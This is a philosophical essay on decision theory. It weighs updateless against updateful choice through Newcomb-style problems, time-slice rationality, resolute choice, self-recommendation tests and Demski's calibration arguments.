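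Hedden rejects this conclusion in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015). On his view, the physicists may disagree only because their evidence differs. If they had the same evidence, they would have to agree, and the same goes for Frank's successive selves. He argues that what you ought to believe now doesn't depend directly on what you believe at other times (Synchronicity), and that your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes (Impartiality). Sarah Moss has defended a similar view.

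One of Hedden's arguments concerns personal identity. A machine scans a woman in New York, vaporises her body and creates two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original, but we can work out what the Los Angeles duplicate should believe from her present evidence without settling that dispute. Conditionalization, understood as a rule about a person's earlier and later credences, constrains her only if she is the same person as the original. The rule could use psychological continuity instead of identity, but continuity comes in degrees, and Hedden asks why it should bear on what is true.

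His other argument appeals to a mild form of internalism. Being rational means believing and behaving sensibly given your perspective, which consists of your present mental state. What you used to think matters only if it has left some trace there, such as a memory.

Hedden replaces conditionalization with the rule that, at each moment, you should condition the uniquely rational prior on all the evidence you have then. Cassell's *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* objects that this can give an agent contradictory evidence. If something seems true to you, then seems false a moment later, and you remember the first impression, you would have to condition on both. Many philosophers also doubt that there is a uniquely rational prior. Without one, Hedden would find it harder to criticise Frank, whose selves might each be using a different but permissible prior.

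Even if Hedden is right, his two theses don't rule out updatelessness. The updateless rule "perform the act that the best policy under the rational prior assigns to your present evidence" mentions no past self and applies equally to either duplicate. UDT needs a prior, but no one has to have held it. Hedden's arguments therefore count against loyalty to one's past self. To conclude that the agent should take both boxes, we also need the premise that an agent should judge its acts by its updated credences.

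### Intending and binding

DiGiovanni argues for that premise. He treats you at time 0 and you at time 1 as two decision-makers who share most of their values. Their choices may together produce a worse result by those shared values than another sequence of choices would have. But neither chose the whole sequence, so this doesn't show that either was irrational.

The earlier self can still influence the later one. If it can make itself psychologically unable to take the small box, DiGiovanni thinks it should, and explaining why doesn't require an updateless theory. But intending to leave the small box neither forces nor obliges the later self to leave it, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

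One might object that people carry out intentions all the time, even though some time always passes between intending and acting. DiGiovanni answers that usually nothing relevant has changed by the time we act, or the intention has already settled what we will do. We also sometimes push our future selves into things they would rather not do. But once you have dragged yourself to the gym, working out may be easier than going home, whereas DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine psyching himself up so much that, with both boxes open in front of him, he would feel worse about taking them.

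DiGiovanni makes the same point about Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if the driver predicts that he will pay on arrival. In the desert, the man would gladly rig up a bomb to blow off his own arm if he failed to pay. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni compares this to asking why the man's mother shouldn't burn $5 if the driver demands it after she finds them both safe in the city. She values her son's life as much as he does, but burning the money can't help save him now.

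DiGiovanni holds that an agent wins if it does best from the perspective it has when it acts. Someone might object that the later self should choose the policy that earns the most money. He replies that this objection assumes updatelessness, because the policy earns the most only under a prior that is uncertain about the boxes. The reply is fair, but his own argument has a similar gap. He sees no independent reason to judge winning from any perspective "other than the agent's own". This favours the later self only if the agent is the later self, rather than someone who exists at both times.

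DiGiovanni grants that the earlier self may have good reason to convince itself of updatelessness. He worries that people will apply it where this reason is missing. For instance, you had no earlier self who wondered, before you existed, whether you would be born. People may also mistake their intentions for commitments, and give up money without having secured anything in return.

Defenders of time-slice rationality need to explain why some sequences of choices look foolish. Suppose you pay a nickel to trade your banana for an apple and then another nickel to trade back. The philosopher Doody suggests that we want to tell flattering but plausible stories about ourselves, and that such behaviour seems irrational when we had a chance to hide something unflattering and didn't. If so, our reaction to the trades doesn't show that rationality places requirements on us across time.

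### Carrying out the plan

A planner who foresees that their preferences will change can respond in two ways. A sophisticated chooser predicts what their later selves will do, treats those choices as fixed, and picks the best plan that those selves will carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best overall and sticks to it. Edward McClennen developed the idea of resolute choice, and David Gauthier defended a related view.

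Suppose both agents learn about the transparent boxes before the predictor acts. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would take both boxes, so it plans to do that and expects $11,000. It is dynamically consistent in that it carries out its plan and never wishes to depart from it, but it achieves this by rejecting in advance any plan its later self would abandon. It would still pay up to $979,010 for a device that forced it to leave the $1,000, because the device would let it carry out a better plan. So it fails the stricter test of never wanting to restrict its future self's freedom.

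The table compares the agents' expected winnings before anything happens, in this problem and in the $100 mugging.

| Agent | Transparent boxes | Mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated, no binding device | $11,000 | $0 |
| Sophisticated, with a binding device that costs $100 | $989,910 | $350 |
| Resolute | $990,010 | $450 |

The usual pragmatic argument for resolute choice is that the resolute agent does for free what the sophisticated agent would pay for a device to make it do. On this view, an agent wins if its whole course of action goes best, as judged when it made the plan. The figures in the table therefore use the earlier self's probabilities. This matters less with the boxes, because the resolute agent will usually be richer afterwards too. But in the mugging, once the coin has landed heads, the resolute agent is $100 poorer than a sophisticated agent without a device. Someone who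 doubts that the earlier self's probabilities should count will not be persuaded by the $450.

In work from the 1990s, Gauthier proposed that an agent should continue with a plan if it expects to do better by continuing than it would have done had it never adopted the plan. The agent looking at the million passes this test, since without the plan it would probably have had only $1,000, and the hitchhiker passes because he would have died in the desert. The mugged agent fails because without the plan it would still have its $100. The test therefore gives the later self a reason to keep to a plan that has benefited it. However, a good predictor would expect an agent using the test to refuse to pay in the mugging, so the agent would get nothing on tails.

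A forum post titled *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that UDT and its relatives make more sense as theories of commitment than as theories of rational choice. You commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. When the time comes, you keep the commitment out of loyalty to your past self, and you needn't claim that the act is rational. The post addresses the worry that intentions don't bind by pointing out that brains are physical systems which can alter their own future states. For example, people do sometimes get up early because they told themselves to the night before. The post leaves open, as an empirical question, whether anyone could keep such a commitment when their life was at stake.

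### Would a decision theory choose itself?

A test suggested by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in 1982 may let us criticise sophisticated choice without relying on the earlier self's opinion of one particular plan. The test checks which decision theory a given theory recommends adopting. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) gives a precise version. A theory is self-recommending relative to particular credences and utilities if, using them, it ranks the strategy its followers would carry out among the best. Meacham restricts the test to agents who expect to update by conditionalization, keep the same utilities and follow the theory without lapses.

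Evidential decision theory fails in the transparent-boxes case because, before the agent sees the boxes, it ranks the strategy of leaving the small box above the strategy its followers will carry out. Causal decision theory fails in a case with no predictor. Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many pieces, first half of it, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, at ever shorter intervals. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, God expels her from Eden and she loses 10. Whatever she does about the others, accepting one more piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. So she accepts each piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Taking only the first hundred would have given her nearly 1.

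Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who devised this case, think it shows only how useful it is to be able to bind oneself, not that the theory is at fault. Meacham formulates the principle behind this defence, that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He shows that if we accept the principle, both evidential and causal decision theory become self-recommending for agents who can bind themselves, but he argues that we should reject it. Binding may also come too late. If a predictor fills the boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem before a causal decision theorist is born, no device she buys can influence the prediction, and she still takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

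Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, argues that no theory that fails the self-recommendation test can be correct. Such a theory forbids its own use, so if it were correct, it would be irrational to make decisions with the correct account of rationality, which Pettigrew thinks is absurd. Passing the test is not enough to make a theory correct, though, since a theory that permitted everything would pass.

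This argument is less convincing when predictors are involved. Pettigrew measures the value of using a theory by the value of the acts it selects, and assumes that those acts don't affect how likely each state of the world is. This measure fails when a predictor rewards people for what they would do. It could then be bad to be someone who follows the correct theory, just as it would be if a tyrant imprisoned everyone who did. Fullhart argues more generally that a self-defeating theory can still be consistent, guide action and serve as a standard for criticism.

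Pettigrew also notes that his test needs only a single decision, so it avoids the usual complaint that a sequence of choices belongs to several selves. But the agent evaluates theories before it faces that decision. With the transparent boxes, it uses the credences it had before it saw the million. UDT does well on the test if we use its own prior, as the self-endorsement theorems suggest, but this shows only that the earlier self approves of UDT.

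### One question or two?

Both selves may be right. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) says we can assess acts, characters, rules and anything else by their expected utility, and these assessments needn't agree. He calls this global expected utility theory and favours its causal version. In a prisoner's dilemma, it may be right to defect and yet better to be the sort of person who cooperates. With the transparent boxes, the right act would be to take both, even though the right disposition to have had would be to leave the small one.

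MacAskill defends the verdict about acts with a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain what state the world is in, and what each act will yield, should choose the act with the highest utility. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and taking it will burn you to death. The right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, put the bomb in the left box because she expected you to take the right one. If she had expected you to take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it.

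From the earlier perspective, the policy of taking the left box even when you see a bomb in it saves $100 almost every time. It is the better policy unless avoiding the death is worth more than 10²⁶ dollars, which is $100 times a trillion trillion. MacAskill thinks someone who can see the bomb should obviously pay the $100.

Guaranteed Payoffs is intuitively powerful, but using it as a premise assumes the later self's perspective, because an updateless agent denies that certainty about its own situation makes the other possibilities irrelevant. Demski replied in the comments that taking the left box is optimal under the probabilities that define the problem.

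MacAskill also objected to judging by the prior. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, then tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He argued that you shouldn't order avocado just because it looked best under your prior. Demski replied that the best policy under the prior is to order whichever you turn out to like, so the two selves agree, as they do in the umbrella case.

In *Coherent Care*, Demski reports from conversation that the philosopher Daniel Herrmann holds a view like MacAskill's, on which the theories answer different questions. Wyeth, in *action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, divides the subject further. Action theory asks which act is best for a decision-maker isolated from the rest of the world. Policy theory lets the environment respond to the agent's policy, and agent theory asks which agent is best to build. In the ordinary Newcomb problem,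 Wyeth would take one box because he might be a simulation, but would take both if he knew he wasn't. Yet someone designing an agent for a world full of such predictors should build one that takes one box. Wyeth still sees the questions as connected, since he thinks agent theory should ultimately settle which theory of choice is better.

On the compatibilist view, an act wins if it has the best results now, and a disposition wins if having it leads to the best results. But the agent in front of the boxes still has to choose, and MacAskill recommends taking both. He would call leaving the small box an irrational act that results from a rational disposition. The later self's perspective therefore determines what the agent should do, while the earlier self's perspective applies only to evaluating the agent's disposition.

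The distinction between acts and dispositions also doesn't match the distinction between the two selves. Suppose the agent first hears of the mugging after the coin has landed heads. If it evaluates dispositions by its current credences, being disposed to pay in this game is worth −$100, just as the act is. The post on commitment makes a similar objection to MacAskill's global theory, using a mugging whose coin could only ever have landed one way. To conclude that the agent should pay, one has to give weight again to the outcome that didn't happen, and evaluating dispositions instead of acts doesn't do that.

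### Demski's case against the truce

*Coherent Care* argues that we shouldn't accept the truce because it rests on too narrow an idea of a decision problem. Philosophers often treat a decision problem as an agent's beliefs, preferences and available acts at some moment, which Demski calls a decision point. A decision procedure takes a decision point and returns an act. A decision problem, in his sense, takes a decision procedure and returns a world, partly by chance. That world can depend on how the procedure acts at several decision points, but not on the procedure's code.

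The transparent boxes then become a short program:

1. Ask the procedure what it does when it sees that the large box is full.
2. If it leaves the small box, fill the large box with probability 99%. Otherwise, fill it with probability 1%.
3. Show the agent the boxes, ask the procedure again, and pay out.

We can put any procedure into this program and calculate how well it does on average. Some familiar problems don't work with every procedure. In the Smoking Lesion, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Causal decision theory recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it. But if everyone in the problem followed that advice, people would smoke whether or not they had the gene, and smoking would no longer be a sign of it. An agent that knows it follows causal decision theory therefore can't believe the statistics apply to it. Demski thinks it is unfair to give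 an agent false beliefs about its situation and then criticise its choice.

He offers two ways to make this requirement precise. Under *observation calibration*, the agent's credences after observing o must equal the true probabilities given o, which depend on how the procedure behaves in the problem. An agent that sees the million and is certain it is there meets this condition. The predictor may still ask what the agent would do if it saw a full box, even if the box is never actually full. Updateless theories do well in such problems because how the agent would act in these hypothetical cases affects what it gets.

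*Subjective-state calibration* also counts the occasions when someone merely imagines the agent. The agent's beliefs must be accurate across all the occasions on which the procedure receives them, so an agent certain that it sees a real million is miscalibrated, because the predictor also asks about a full box before there is one. The agent should believe only that it seems to see a full box. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent leaves the small box. It then seems to see a full box twice, once in the predictor's imagination and once in reality, so let it give each a credence of 1/2. If it is imaginary, leaving the small box raises the real agent's winnings from $1,000 to $1,000,000. If it is real, leaving the box costs $1,000. By causal reasoning, leaving it is worth

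0.5 × $999,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,000.

This condition favours updateful theories because it gives the later self enough uncertainty to reach the earlier self's answer, as the simulation argument did in the mugging. It also makes the agent's beliefs depend on the predictor's idle thoughts. If the predictor imagines the agent seeing a full box and then ignores the result, the imagining can change what a calibrated agent should believe, though it makes no difference under observation calibration.

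Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems more general. We can redescribe almost any problem that meets the other condition so that it meets this one, but the reverse seems to require limits on what predictors can imagine. He could still imagine deciding that the two are equally general. He argues that if we accept observation calibration and judge procedures by their average results, it no longer matters whether we ask about acts or policies, because either way the better procedure leaves the small box.

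For Demski, winning means a high average over the whole decision problem. This is a clear standard for anyone designing an agent, but it is the earlier self's standard. The average includes cases where the large box is empty, and an agent that sees a million dollars knows it isn't in one of those cases. DiGiovanni could accept all of Demski's calculations and reply that they only rank designs. Calibration doesn't settle the matter either, because the later self's beliefs about the million are perfectly calibrated in the observational sense.

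David Lewis resisted a requirement of this kind because he thought decision theory should also advise partly rational agents, who may not know themselves well. Demski replies that this makes sense for someone giving advice, but that a designer doesn't introduce flaws on purpose.

### Should an agent's parts fight?

Demski has another argument, which doesn't depend on taking the designer's point of view. The parts of agents we find in nature mostly serve common purposes and don't work against each other. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. So good advice to an agent shouldn't set its decision points against one another, even if we prefer subjective-state calibration.

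Demski suggests that this could be made precise by requiring Pareto-optimality, meaning that no other procedure should be better for one of the agent's decision points without being worse for another. This would rule out Eve's behaviour, since all her selves would rather stop after a hundred pieces than lose Eden. It would also rule out refusing both halves of the double mugging, because the self that sees heads and the self that sees tails would each gain $900 by accepting.

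But the principle doesn't require the agent to leave the small box. The self that sees the million is certain of it, so leaving the $1,000 makes that self worse off by its own estimate. Paying in the original mugging likewise makes the self that pays worse off, so taking both boxes and refusing to pay are already Pareto-optimal. The principle rules out choices that every self regrets, but it can't decide between selves whose interests conflict.

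As an alternative to Pareto-optimality, Demski suggests adapting Geometric UDT by dividing the possible worlds according to what the agent might turn out to care about. As in the original version, a finer division can make the agent more updateful. For example, an agent might refuse to pay the mugger because it wants money in the real world, and its uncertainty about which world is real is part of its uncertainty about its own goals. Demski says he hasn't fully worked this out. If the approach works, an agent could be updateful or updateless without internal conflict, depending on what it cares about, but this wouldn't show that every agent should pay.

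### Probabilities as degrees of caring

Dai and others have explored a related idea, that a prior measures how much an agent cares about each possible world. UDT's formula lends itself to this reading because it uses the prior and the utilities only as a product, P(w) × U(w, π). In the mugging, no policy choice could distinguish an agent that gives tails a probability of 1/2 and values a dollar equally in both worlds from one that gives tails a probability of 1/11 and values a dollar there ten times as much as in the heads world.

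On this reading, the agent pays if it cares about the tails world more than one-tenth as much as the heads world. When it sees the coin land heads, it learns which world it is in, but this gives it no reason to care less about the other one. An updateful agent that refuses has, in effect, stopped caring about the tails world. A commenter on DiGiovanni's post similarly said that the earlier self cares about both branches, while the self that has seen the coin cares only about its own.

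The conflict then looks like one between someone who plans to carry an umbrella and their later self, who has come to hate carrying things. The earlier self has a reason to protect its values from change, but the later self makes no mistake in acting on its own. Neither can settle the dispute by arguing that the other misunderstands the coin. If winning means satisfying the agent's values, the two selves disagree about what counts as winning.

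This reading may not suit people, who often care about themselves in particular. In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Dai pointed out that UDT assigns utility to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Suppose the predictor in the bomb case simulated you seeing a bomb. You now see one and don't know whether you are the simulation. If you are, your choice doesn't affect you, because the simulation ends as soon as you choose. If you are real, taking the left box will kill you. A selfish person would therefore pay $100 for the right box. Someone objected that this person would have committed to the left box before opening their eyes. Dai replied that the person hadn't in fact committed. Dai didn't know how to answer such a person without showing that selfish values of this kind are wrong.

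Treating the prior as a measure of how much an agent cares about each world also makes a bad prior harder to criticise. If an agent expects a coin to be fair, we can show it that it is probably wrong with a record of tosses in which 95% landed heads. But an agent that cares equally about worlds where the coin lands heads and worlds where it lands tails has made no factual error. Nor would an agent that burned its money on Earth because it still cared about Lizard World. Its later self could call this a waste, but it would be objecting to the earlier self's values, and no observation of Earth would prove those values false.
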